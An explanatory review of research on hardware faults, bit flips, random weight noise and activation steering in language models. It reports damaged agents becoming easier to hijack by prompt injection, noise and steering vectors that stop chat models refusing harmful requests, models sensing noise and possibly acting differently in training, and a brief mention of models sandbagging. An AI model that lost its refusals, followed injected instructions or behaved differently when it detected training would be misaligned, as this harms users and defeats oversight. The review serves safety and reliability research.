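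Removing a tiny fraction of a model's weights can leave it fluent but wrong. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) removed 8,000 selected weights from Qwen3-4B, about two in every million. They then gave it a problem in which Greg finds $20 and splits it equally with his three younger siblings. One version of the damaged model repeated "Greg" without end. Another wrote a fluent solution but divided the money by three, leaving Greg out. When they removed the same number of weights chosen in other ways, the model still solved the problem. Leaving Greg out could be a counting mistake as easily as a judgment about what he deserves, and there is no evidence that the model shortchanged people elsewhere.

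### Why a reversed sign does not reverse a goal

Flipping the sign of one weight doesn't normally turn a helpful model into a harmful one, and a small example shows why. Galil and colleagues illustrate their sign flips with an edge detector, a grid of nine weights that an image classifier slides across a picture. A standard version has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row. The detector multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds the results.

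Bright pixels have the value 10 and dark pixels 0. The table compares the original detector with two altered versions, one with every sign reversed and one with only the 2 changed to −2.

| Part of the picture | Original | All signs reversed | One sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright above, dark below | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Dark above, bright below | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| Bright all over | 0 | 0 | −40 |
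| Dark all over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the signs are reversed, the detector still finds the same edges but reports them with the opposite sign. Reversing only one sign makes it give the same result for one kind of edge as for a plain bright area and miss the other kind, so it no longer detects edges in any direction. The later layers that depend on this information then receive something close to noise.

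The same reasoning applies more strongly to a language model's goals. A model pursuing the opposite goal would still have to understand the request, know the relevant facts and write sentences. Only its choice among possible answers would have to change. But a single weight takes part in a great many of these computations, so reversing it disturbs the model's understanding and writing as well as its choice. Reversing the reward is different because training then adjusts all the weights together.

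Subramanian and colleagues found something similar when they trained only the most influential weights of OLMo-1B on science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 61% to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights instead raised it to 64%, though they ran that comparison only once. A standard method that makes coordinated changes across whole layers raised it to 67%. Weights that a model needs to produce language can therefore be poor ones to train when trying to change its behavior.

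Some single flips leave part of a network's skill intact. In one of Galil and colleagues' examples, an image model still traced the outline of a dog accurately after a flip but gave it the wrong label. Hong and colleagues found flips that made a classifier mislabel one chosen picture while losing less than 5% of its overall accuracy, which shows that chosen damage can be precise. Both are errors in a working network, and neither involves a policy that carries over from one picture to the next.

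Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping a single bit can turn a model malicious. They flipped bits in versions of the Qwen and DeepSeek language models and report that one flip led a model to tell users that "humans should be exterminated". They had chosen the bits partly because flipping them tended to produce harmful output. For the flips they classed as producing "Artificial Bad Intelligence", 91.2% of the sampled outputs got past the models' safety training.

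The paper's own measurements point to a different diagnosis. Mean accuracy in that group was 0.052, compared with 0.573 after random flips, and the paper describes the effect as "comprehensive collapse". A model this incapable does not meet the definition of lost restraint or of an altered aim, even if one of its sentences is alarming.

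## Hardware faults while a model is served or trained

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. One user quoted by Gizmodo said that replies would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense". VentureBeat (2024) reported that others got unintelligible mixtures of Spanish and English, made-up words, or phrases repeated over and over. One reply, quoted in Business Insider's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why*, went from cheerful "Spanglish" to an offer to "grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type".

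OpenAI explained the failure in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the software represents each token by a number. A change meant to improve the service introduced a bug into the step that picks these numbers, so the model picked slightly wrong ones. The bug involved the *kernels*, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on GPUs (the chips that run most AI models). The kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. About seven and a half hours after its first public notice of the problem, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was working normally.

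The account does not mention damage to the model's weights or the chips. But a defective chip can cause the same problem, in which correct weights go through wrong arithmetic without any error being reported. The replies here were incoherent. They kept some English grammar, but the words made no sense together, and users noticed quickly.

### Soft errors and lasting defects

A *soft error* corrupts data without damaging the chip. Radiation or a voltage disturbance can flip a bit, and the error may disappear when the computer repeats the calculation. Chips can also have lasting defects, from manufacturing or age, that cause errors only at high temperatures or under heavy load. Either kind of fault can cause silent data corruption.

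*Error-correcting memory* stores extra bits alongside the data, usually enough to repair one wrong bit in a block or to detect two without repairing them. Researchers who simulate memory faults therefore often flip two bits in the same weight. A computer with this kind of memory should detect such an error, so the simulation is most realistic for systems that lack the protection or ignore the warning.

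*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists typical error rates for different hardware. In a data center with error-correcting memory, between one bit in a trillion and one in 100 billion is wrong. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so it would have about one wrong bit at most. On hardware exposed to radiation, such as in a satellite, the rate can reach one in 100,000, which would give the same model more than a million wrong bits.

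### How often a fault spoils an answer

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits inside a GPU while it ran six small language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. Each flip changed a value that a randomly selected instruction was about to use. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight flips per run.

On average, a single flip had no effect on the output in 78.3% of runs. With eight flips, only 14.4% of runs were unaffected. If each flip independently had a 78.3% chance of having no effect, eight flips would have no effect about 14% of the time (0.783⁸). The close match suggests that more faults are worse mainly because each one is another chance to affect the output.

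Many of the affected runs crashed. A flipped bit can corrupt a memory address as well as a number in the model's calculations, and the GPU stops a program that tries to use an invalid address. Simulations that only alter weights or activations don't reproduce these crashes. For most bit positions, crashes were far more common than silent errors, which occurred in about 1% of runs or fewer. Flips in the highest exponent bit, however, caused silent errors in as many as 24.2% of runs.

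Chai and colleagues counted any change to the output, even a single token, as silent corruption, so a harmless synonym and a page of gibberish fell into the same category.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults into open language models, one at a time. They sorted the wrong answers to a set of school mathematics problems into "distorted" outputs, which contained repeated or meaningless tokens, and "subtly wrong" outputs, which were readable but incorrect. After two bit flips in a stored weight, 13.28% of outputs were distorted, compared with about 1% after a fault in the arithmetic. Flips in the fraction bits never produced a distorted output.

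Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in every combination of model and fault except Qwen2.5-7B with a damaged weight. In one example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the model carried the mistake through to a tidy but wrong final answer.

This does not prove that faults usually cause plausible errors. Sun and colleagues counted every answer that disagreed with the answer key as corrupted, but healthy models also get some of these problems wrong. Damaged weights reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 13.09% relative to the healthy model, and 13.28% of outputs were distorted. If both figures describe the same model, as seems likely, distorted outputs could account for nearly all the lost accuracy, and many of the subtly wrong answers could be mistakes the healthy model would have made anyway.

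The same problem affects the results of Wen and colleagues. They damaged models at error rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000, then gave them competition mathematics and programming problems. At the lowest rates, most of the failed answers were fluent but illogical. As the rate rose, some mathematics answers switched between languages or stopped early, and eventually the models produced only malformed or repeated tokens. The change was abrupt in programming, where every failed answer above a rate of one in a billion consisted of garbage tokens.

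The progression from faulty reasoning to gibberish is plausible. But at one error per trillion bits, even the largest model tested, with 8 billion weights, would usually have had no flipped bits. Unless the researchers excluded problems that the undamaged models got wrong, many of the illogical answers at low error rates probably had nothing to do with hardware faults.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the accuracy of healthy and damaged models on the same questions. They flipped one bit per trial and repeated each question ten times with different faults. Averaged over their three models, accuracy in the worst setting fell by about four percentage points on a multiple-choice test and five on a programming test. In many settings it fell by less than one point. They didn't report how many of the additional wrong answers were gibberish, so no single study reliably measures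 what shares of outputs are harmless, visibly broken, or plausible but wrong.

### Why some faults die out

A fault may change the model's calculations without changing the token it picks. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, and a fault shifts these to 60% and 30%. If the program always picks the most likely token, it still picks "yes".

Later layers can also weaken a fault. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly level when they injected faults into a model's early and middle layers, but fell when the faults were in the last three or four. They attribute part of the recovery to steps that spread each layer's values over a longer list, which dilutes the error, though steps that shorten the list concentrate it. Faults in the last layers have few later steps to dilute them.

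An arithmetic error usually starts in the activations for a single token, and Sun and colleagues showed an example in which the next rescaling step suppressed it. A damaged weight is used to compute every token, so it affects the whole text. On a programming test, Huang and colleagues' three models averaged 42.4% without faults, 40.2% after an arithmetic fault during prompt processing, and 38.2% after a bit flip in a weight at the same stage.

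Once a fault changes a token, the effect on the rest of the text depends on which token changed. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at each of 16 points in the model's solution. At most points the final answer was right nearly every time, but at two points accuracy fell by as much as 10%. They suspect that tokens like the numbers in a calculation matter more than words like "the". Sun and colleagues also found that models asked to reason step by step coped better with faults, because they could sometimes recover from a corrupted step.

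In the ChatGPT failure, the model had little chance to recover because the faulty kernels could affect every token, and each wrong token made the text that followed harder to predict. This probably explains why replies began normally and then got worse.

### Faults in models that take actions

An *agent* is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as sending messages or making payments. It receives the result of each action before choosing the next one, so a fault can spread in more ways, but the agent also has more chances to detect a mistake.

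Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested how hardware faults affect agents running on three open models with 27 billion to 30 billion weights. They ran the agents 6,814 times, and in more than 4,300 of those runs they flipped two random bits in one weight. Some damaged agents repeated a single token until they reached their output limit, which the researchers call a "token storm". In a test with several rounds of action, this happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of damaged runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from it. But agents sometimes recovered from a malformed command by noticing that it had changed nothing or by checking it against the tool's instructions.

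A few damaged agents stayed fluent and issued valid commands that were wrong. One misread a number, another made an unjustified change to a transaction, and a third sent a report of a problem to the wrong recipient. An agent's errors would count as an altered aim only if they served the same end across many tasks. A mistake is a simpler explanation for the single misdirected report, even though it could look like an attempt to hide something.

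Rubey and colleagues also measured harmful behavior, which few studies of accidental faults do. In one set of scenarios, an agent could take harmful actions while working on its own:

| Model | Harmful actions when healthy | Harmful actions when damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The increase in the first row is weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with about 90 damaged runs per model, and with so few runs a nine-point difference could easily arise by chance. The researchers call for more rigorous statistics. The other two models became slightly less harmful, with no sign that this was more than chance.

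A second test measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a message. The researchers counted only cases where both the healthy and damaged agents completed the user's task, so that a collapsed model could not distort the result. On average, random faults changed the attackers' success rate by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

At least one fault was an exception to the average. Rubey and colleagues ran the whole benchmark on Qwen3.6-27B with one random fault that had earlier caused an attack to succeed. The attackers' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks in a simulated workplace chat system. The damaged agent completed 58% of its users' tasks, compared with 56% before the damage.

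This is the best evidence that an accidental hardware fault could cause coherent misbehavior. The model was still competent, and the change appeared across many tasks. It looks more like lost restraint than an altered aim, because the harmful purposes came from the attackers whose instructions the agent followed. But the researchers chose this fault for its effect and did not report how many random faults have a similar one, though the averages suggest that few do.

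### When the fault occurs during training

A soft error in a model that is answering questions usually affects one reply, but an error during training can enter the weights. At each training step, the computer measures the *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts its training examples. It then calculates the *gradient*, a list of how the loss would change with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights. A wrong gradient leads to wrong adjustments, and later steps build on them.

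Hardware faults are a practical problem for large developers. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to the same cause.

Most experiments simulate these faults, but Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy machine. Both machines in a pair trained the same model with the same settings. Healthy machines always produced identical results, so the researchers could attribute any difference within a pair to the fault.

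Some machines showed no errors in the first test, while on the worst one nearly 3% of the values from one type of layer were wrong. Values were sometimes wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. The gradients were much closer to correct. When the researchers reset the faulty machine's weights to the healthy values after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's total size.

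Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while training an 8-billion-weight model for 2,500 steps. The loss was nearly identical on every machine, but the weights steadily drifted apart. One faulty machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, then began to diverge quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. A small error seems to change the weights slightly, and further training then widens the gap. They concluded that the models were heading for different final solutions. That inference is reasonable, but they ran only the first 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000.

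They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing model, to answer multiple-choice questions. The results on CosmosQA, a reading test, show the usual outcome and the worst one:

| Where training took place | Accuracy | Answers that differed from the healthy machine's |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy machine | 90.79% | none |
| Healthy machine, examples in another order | 89.50% | 6.70% |
| Faulty machine 8 | 89.84% | 6.23% |
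| Faulty machine 6 | 0% | 100% |

On most faulty machines, the damage changed no more answers than shuffling the training examples did. The loss spiked midway through training on two machines, but their models recovered. The model on machine 6 did not recover from a sudden spike near the end of training. Like the models that scored zero after single bit flips, it probably no longer gave usable answers.

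In April 2026, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated such faults to find which cause spikes. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. The worst faults occurred while the computer was calculating the gradient, and some increased the gradient's size from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

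Developers normally limit the damage from large gradients by *clipping* them. If the gradient is larger than a set limit, the program shrinks it:

clipped gradient = gradient × (limit ÷ size of gradient)

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 halves a gradient of size 2. If a fault raises one entry to a million, clipping divides every entry by about a million, which leaves the corrupted entry near 1 and the correct ones close to zero. If the gradient's size becomes infinite, every entry becomes zero and the model learns nothing from that batch of examples. The weights may still change, because the training program also uses a running average of earlier gradients.

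Clipping kept training going, but the loss still rose temporarily after many faults. In the main test, a fault struck about once every 100 steps, far more often than in real training, and lasted one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 37 instead of 33, so the model was somewhat worse at predicting text but had not collapsed. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

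Neither study tested whether faults changed a model's values or safety behavior. Ma and colleagues measured calculation errors, the loss, the weights and accuracy on question-answering tests, while Altenbernd and colleagues measured the loss, the weights and other signs of unstable training. The models they trained from scratch had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals to lose.

The drift in the weights does not show whether a model's goals have changed, because many different sets of weights can produce similar behavior. Shuffling the training examples also changes the weights, and no one supposes that this gives a model new goals. A faulty chip does random damage, so there is no obvious reason for its errors to produce a coherent goal. But safety behavior might weaken even while the loss looks normal. To test this, researchers would have to give matched models safety training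 on healthy and faulty machines and compare their answers to harmless and harmful requests.

### What each protection catches

Error-correcting memory protects stored data, but it cannot detect a wrong multiplication. Engineers can catch that error with a *checksum*. Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by a weight of 4, giving 8 and 12. Adding the inputs first and then multiplying by the weight gives 5 × 4 = 20, which matches 8 + 12. If a fault turns the 12 into 140, the outputs add up to 148 and no longer match.

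The check doesn't detect a weight that was already wrong. If the 4 has become a 5, the products are 10 and 15, and both totals are 25. Repeating the calculation doesn't detect the error either, because a damaged weight gives the same wrong result each time.

Checksums have worked better in simulations than on real faulty machines. Huang and colleagues applied them to about a third of the matrix arithmetic in their models and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. When Ma and colleagues tried a checksum during training, it raised frequent alarms on only one of their faulty machines. The errors may have been too small or too rare for the check to catch, or may have occurred outside the multiplications it covered. Computing the checksums may also have reduced the load on the chips enough to make faults less frequent.

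Recomputation is more promising for errors that come and go. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated any training step in which the size of the weight adjustments changed suddenly. This brought the final loss back to its normal level and slowed training by about 1%. However, they did not inject faults during the repeated step, and a defective chip might produce the same error again. Ma and colleagues suggest having a second machine repeat part of the work and comparing the gradients.

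For models in use, Huang and colleagues generated the first token twice and started again if the two copies differed. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults they tested and increased the wait for the first token by 3.37%. It missed some faults that had corrupted the model's stored record of the prompt, because both copies relied on that record. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues instead limited activations to their normal range. This reduced silent corruption by 92.92% and increased running time by 3.42%.

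| Protection | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two wrong bits in a block of stored data | Three or more wrong bits, and all errors in arithmetic |
| Checksums on multiplication | Large errors in the products | Weights that were already wrong, small errors, and faults in other operations |
| Repeating a calculation | Errors that come and go | Damaged weights, and faults that recur in the same way |
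| Limits on activations | Extreme values | Errors within the normal range |
| Checks on the output | Gibberish, endless repetition and malformed commands | Fluent wrong answers and valid but harmful commands |

An output check would stop a token storm, but the agent that became easier to attack would pass it because its replies were fluent and its commands were valid. Detecting that kind of damage requires either checking the weights, for example against a clean copy, or retesting the model's behavior.

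Some of these protections would also have missed the ChatGPT bug. Error-correcting memory would have detected no errors in the stored weights, and a second run with the same kernels on the same GPUs might have produced the same wrong output. *Ekka*, a debugging system for silent errors in the software that runs language models, compares the faulty software with a trusted implementation of the same model. This can locate the source of a wrong answer even when the software gives that answer on every run.

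## Random noise added to chat models

A hardware fault usually corrupts only a few numbers, while random noise changes every weight slightly and makes none of them enormous. A model is therefore more likely to stay fluent with noise, and researchers can increase the noise in steps to see which abilities fail first. In some chat models, refusals of harmful requests disappeared while the model could still write clear English and do simple arithmetic. It is less certain that refusal generally fails first, and much of the uncertainty comes from how researchers scored the answers.

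### The safety basin

The finding originated with Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024). In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, they moved the weights of chat models away from their trained values and counted how often the models still refused harmful requests. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo safety training, which suggested that almost any small change to a safe model's weights might end its refusals.

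For each weight, Peng and colleagues drew a random number from a bell curve. They then scaled these numbers separately in each layer:

noise in a layer = α × (random numbers ÷ size of the random numbers) × size of the layer's weights

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scaling keeps the ratio of noise to weights the same in every layer, and α sets that ratio. If a layer's weights are typically about 0.02 away from zero, an α of 0.25 moves each of them by about 0.005. A negative α subtracts the same random numbers, so −0.25 and +0.25 move every weight equally far in opposite directions.

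The main tests covered versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama 2), each with 7 or 8 billion weights. At about 20 values of α, each model responded to 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. The models always produced the most likely next word, and compliance was measured by searching their responses for refusal phrases.

Without noise, none of the four models complied with more than 2.5% of the full collection. With light noise, they kept refusing about as reliably as before. Beyond a certain amount of noise, the harmful-compliance rate jumped, a change Peng and colleagues call "as steep as a step function". They use the term *safety basin* for the region around the original weights where refusals hold. Its width and depth differed between models. A 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight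 one.

Peng and colleagues also tested the smaller Llama 2 model on MMLU questions about algebra, American history and foreign policy. Its scores changed gradually as the noise increased, without the same sudden drop, and in two of the subjects it did best with a little noise. (Noise can also raise the scores of models that underperform on purpose, and Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) use this to detect them in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*.) Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

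They also printed some of Llama 2's answers to two prompts along one random direction. One prompt was a question about how much a company spends in total if it spends $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The other was a harmful request from AdvBench.

| α | Answer to the sum | Answer to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | $12,000, which is correct | Fluent, with no refusal |
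| 0 | $12,000 | Refusal |
| +0.25 | Complains that the question is unclear | Refusal |
| +0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At −0.25, the model appears to have lost a restraint but kept its competence. At +0.25, it kept the restraint but got the arithmetic wrong. Both models contain the same amount of noise, so the amount alone does not determine which ability fails first. The table covers only two questions and one random direction, so it can show that both outcomes occur but not how often.

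### Gibberish that counts as compliance

The search for refusal phrases scores the gibberish at both ends of the table as full compliance, so some of the sudden loss of safety that Peng and colleagues measured must be incoherence. The search can also find refusals where there are none. When they tested Llama 2 before its safety training, using the chat version's standard instructions, the model sometimes repeated those instructions, and the search counted the repetition as a refusal.

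In the first of two checks, Peng and colleagues measured Llama 2's perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts along one random direction. Perplexity stayed low for α between −0.4 and 0.4, even where the harmful-compliance rate was high, which is good evidence that a fluent model can stop refusing. Perplexity rose in the remaining fifth of the tested range, so the compliance rate there is weak evidence about the model's restraint.

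Their second check replaced the phrase search with Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The basin appeared again, both on AdvBench and on requests based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, so it isn't just a product of the phrase list. But Peng and colleagues describe a shape similar to the original one, which suggests that the classifier may have marked some gibberish as unsafe too. If it had marked gibberish as safe, the rate of unsafe responses should have risen at the edge of the basin and fallen again near ±0.5.

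Neither check shows that the fluent answers would have helped someone planning harm. The published excerpt of the −0.25 answer is general planning advice with no technical detail. Souly and colleagues' judge, which rates how specific and convincing a response is, would probably score it low. The model had stopped refusing, but the noise may have damaged the knowledge it would need to help.

### What the basin explains about fine-tuning

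Peng and colleagues wanted to use the basin to predict which models would lose their refusals during later training. They therefore summarized it in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − harmful-compliance rate in percent)

They averaged over noisy versions of the model, leaving out any that complied with every request. Llama 3 scored highest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. The score measures the basin's depth better than its width. A model that refused every request up to an α of 0.1 and none beyond it would score 100, the same as a model that refused every request up to 0.4.

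The score also depends on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an early version of Mistral, its VISAGE score fell from 74 to 21. The weights were the same in both tests, so the basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

In the fine-tuning experiments, ten harmful examples raised the harmful-compliance rate on all 520 requests to 85.2% in Llama 2 and 89.2% in Vicuna. Llama 2 had the higher VISAGE score, as the theory predicts, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence because the order would match the prediction half the time by chance. With 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's rate reached 95.4%, but it was only 0.2% when the researchers mixed in 100 safe examples.

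Peng and colleagues plotted the weights after each round of training. Training on harmful examples moved the model steadily away from its starting point and out of the basin, while training on the mixture kept it inside. The plot is a helpful description but explains little, because they drew it through the finished models and already knew that one of them was unsafe. The path to that model had to cross the basin's edge somewhere.

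The width of the basin under random noise is also weak evidence of how far fine-tuning must move a model to remove its refusals. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a model with 7 billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, according to a formula that Peng and colleagues cite. Random noise therefore moves a model almost no distance in the direction that harmful training takes, so a model could tolerate a lot of noise and still lose its refusals after a small change in that direction.

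### Newer models and a competing account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the basin again in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and averaged over 100 random directions, where Peng and colleagues had mostly used three. They then fine-tuned each model on 3,000 harmless examples drawn at random from a public collection:

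| Model | VISAGE before | VISAGE after | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 | 57.0 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7 | 52.8 | 3.2% | 9.8% |

Ordinary training had weakened the refusals and made the remaining ones less resistant to noise. The results depended on the training examples. When Bach and colleagues picked examples that required only moderate weight changes, Qwen's VISAGE score fell to 65.5 and its harmful-compliance rate rose to 5.8%. They set the noise range separately for each model, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

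These results support the existence of a safety basin, but they don't show that only safety has one. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found basins for other abilities in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. On their account, pretraining creates a basin of basic abilities, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, programming and safety. A model performs almost equally well anywhere inside a basin but loses the corresponding ability outside it.

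Chen and colleagues compared the basins in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was as wide as the one for basic ability. In a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, it was narrower. Noise strong enough to stop the first two models from refusing would therefore tend to break the rest of their behavior too, making them incoherent. Only the Mistral model had a clear range of noise in which it could stop refusing and keep its basic abilities.

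They attribute the gradual decline in Peng and colleagues' test scores to how that study measured ability. This is plausible because Llama 2 answers fewer than half of MMLU questions correctly and guessing earns 25%, so its score can fall by little more than 20 points even if it loses all ability. Its harmful-compliance rate, by contrast, can rise by almost 100 points. The MMLU questions also vary in difficulty, so a model may lose the ability to answer them at different levels of noise, whereas AdvBench consists of blunt instructions that a model might stop refusing at about the same level.

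### Random directions in the activations

Noise can also enter through the activations, with the stored weights left alone. The best evidence comes from research on *activation steering*, in which an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations to encourage some behavior, such as writing in Portuguese. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, wanted to know whether steering could weaken refusals by accident, and they used random vectors for comparison:

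new activations = old activations + c × average size of the activations × random vector of length 1

The researchers added the same vector at one layer for every word of the request and the reply. Unlike new noise drawn for each word, this pushes the whole text in one direction. It still counts as random damage because nobody chose the direction for its effect.

The added vector can be large without making the model incompetent. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the existing activation vector, so adding one with c at 0.75 makes the activation vector √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long. After the next layer rescales it, the original signal keeps 80% of its strength. At this setting, Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU.

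Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random vectors on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of harm. The models complied with none of the requests without a vector, but adding one made Llama comply 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%.

These rates are much lower than the near-total compliance outside the safety basin, but they are better evidence of lost restraint. Another language model judged the responses, with instructions to count a response as harmful only if it gave real help and to count all gibberish as safe. People checked 100 of the responses that the judge had called harmful and agreed with 94. The two scoring methods treat the same output quite differently:

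| Response to a harmful request | Search for refusal phrases | Judge used by Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Harmful | Safe |
| Fluent but too vague to help | Harmful | Safe |
| A refusal phrase followed by real help | Safe | Harmful |
| Plain refusal | Safe | Safe |

The judge's rule also affects how compliance appears to change as the vectors get stronger. On a single harmful request, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% when c was 0.75, then declined because stronger vectors made the model write nonsense. Llama's compliance with the same request reached 18% when c was 2. Falcon went from refusing, to sometimes helping, to writing incoherently. A phrase search would have recorded this as a steady loss of safety.

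In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors produced harmful answers to at least five requests, but a vector that worked on one request usually failed on others. Compliance averaged 13% for requests involving fraud and deception and 0.1% for sexual content. The model seems to have been closer to complying with some requests than with others, and different vectors made it comply with different ones. This pattern is consistent with a loss of restraint and shows no sign that the model gained a new aim.

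The comparison with zero probably exaggerates the effect of the vectors somewhat. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the undamaged model had only one possible answer to each request, while the steered model had 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2 that repeated sampling can produce harmful answers from an undamaged model too. Sampling the undamaged model 1,000 times at an ordinary randomness setting would show how much of the 4.6% is due to the vectors.

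Vectors with a recognizable meaning can do more harm, though most do not. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 vectors that represented concepts, and the average rate of harmful answers was again 4.6%. With the worst vector, which represented modal verbs (words like "might"), the model gave harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests. With another, which represented brand identity, it sometimes opened with a disclaimer about fiction or education and then helped anyway.

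*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which tested six models, reports a more extreme example. Steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised its harmful-compliance rate from 4% to 42%. This is weak evidence about accidental noise, because an engineer would choose such a direction for its effect on the model, even if not to increase harmful compliance.

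### Noise that a model can report

A model may pass a test of competence even though noise has visibly changed its internal processing. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (April 2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues reported that models can often identify which part of a text the noise affected. They gave pairs of sentences to eight models with 8 billion to 36 billion weights. While a model processed one sentence of a pair, they either added random numbers to its activations or set a random share of them to zero (*dropout*). They then asked the model which sentence the noise had affected.

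Guessing would be right half the time. With enough noise, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. As a control, the researchers asked easy questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals. For each model, they found a range of noise levels that affected its answers about the disturbance but left it at least 95% accurate on the easy questions. So the noise was not simply making the models choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

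When models saw only one sentence and were asked whether it had been disturbed, none had a false alarm rate above 12.6%. At the top of the range, most models detected added noise at least 95.9% of the time, but Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered yes. An early version of that model could locate the disturbed sentence more often than chance before it had any safety training, so the ability did not come from learning to refuse.

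Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use such signals to behave differently during training, because some developers apply dropout only then. Any resulting misbehavior would come from the model using the noise as a cue, rather than from damage. However, their questions did not involve harmful requests, and the refusal experiments provide no evidence that models stopped refusing because they detected noise.

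### Why refusal might fail first

Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors meant for harmless purposes, such as making a model follow a data format, made the model less likely to begin its reply with a refusal. They also made its internal representation of harmful requests more like that of harmless ones. Once a model with shallow safety training begins an ordinary answer, it tends to continue it.

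A small, gradual shift in probabilities could explain why the loss of refusal looks so abrupt. Suppose a model gives a refusal opening a probability of 55% and a helpful opening 45%. If noise shifts six percentage points from the first to the second, a program that always picks the likelier opening goes from refusing every time to never refusing. On a mathematics problem, the model has more chances to recover because it can sometimes correct a wrong step later in the solution.

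A second explanation is based on the small share of training that goes to safety. Bach and colleagues draw on a theory that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior when training continues, because pretraining used far more data. Their measurements fit this theory, since the fine-tuned models that lost the most safety also gave answers closest to the pretrained model's.

The theory is harder to apply to random noise, which contains no training examples and does not pull the weights back toward their pretrained values. The changes made by safety training remain under the noise. If those changes were small, the noise could disrupt them before it disrupted the larger structure that supports language. In that case, a noisy chat model should resemble its pretrained version when it stops refusing, which researchers could check by comparing the two models' answers.

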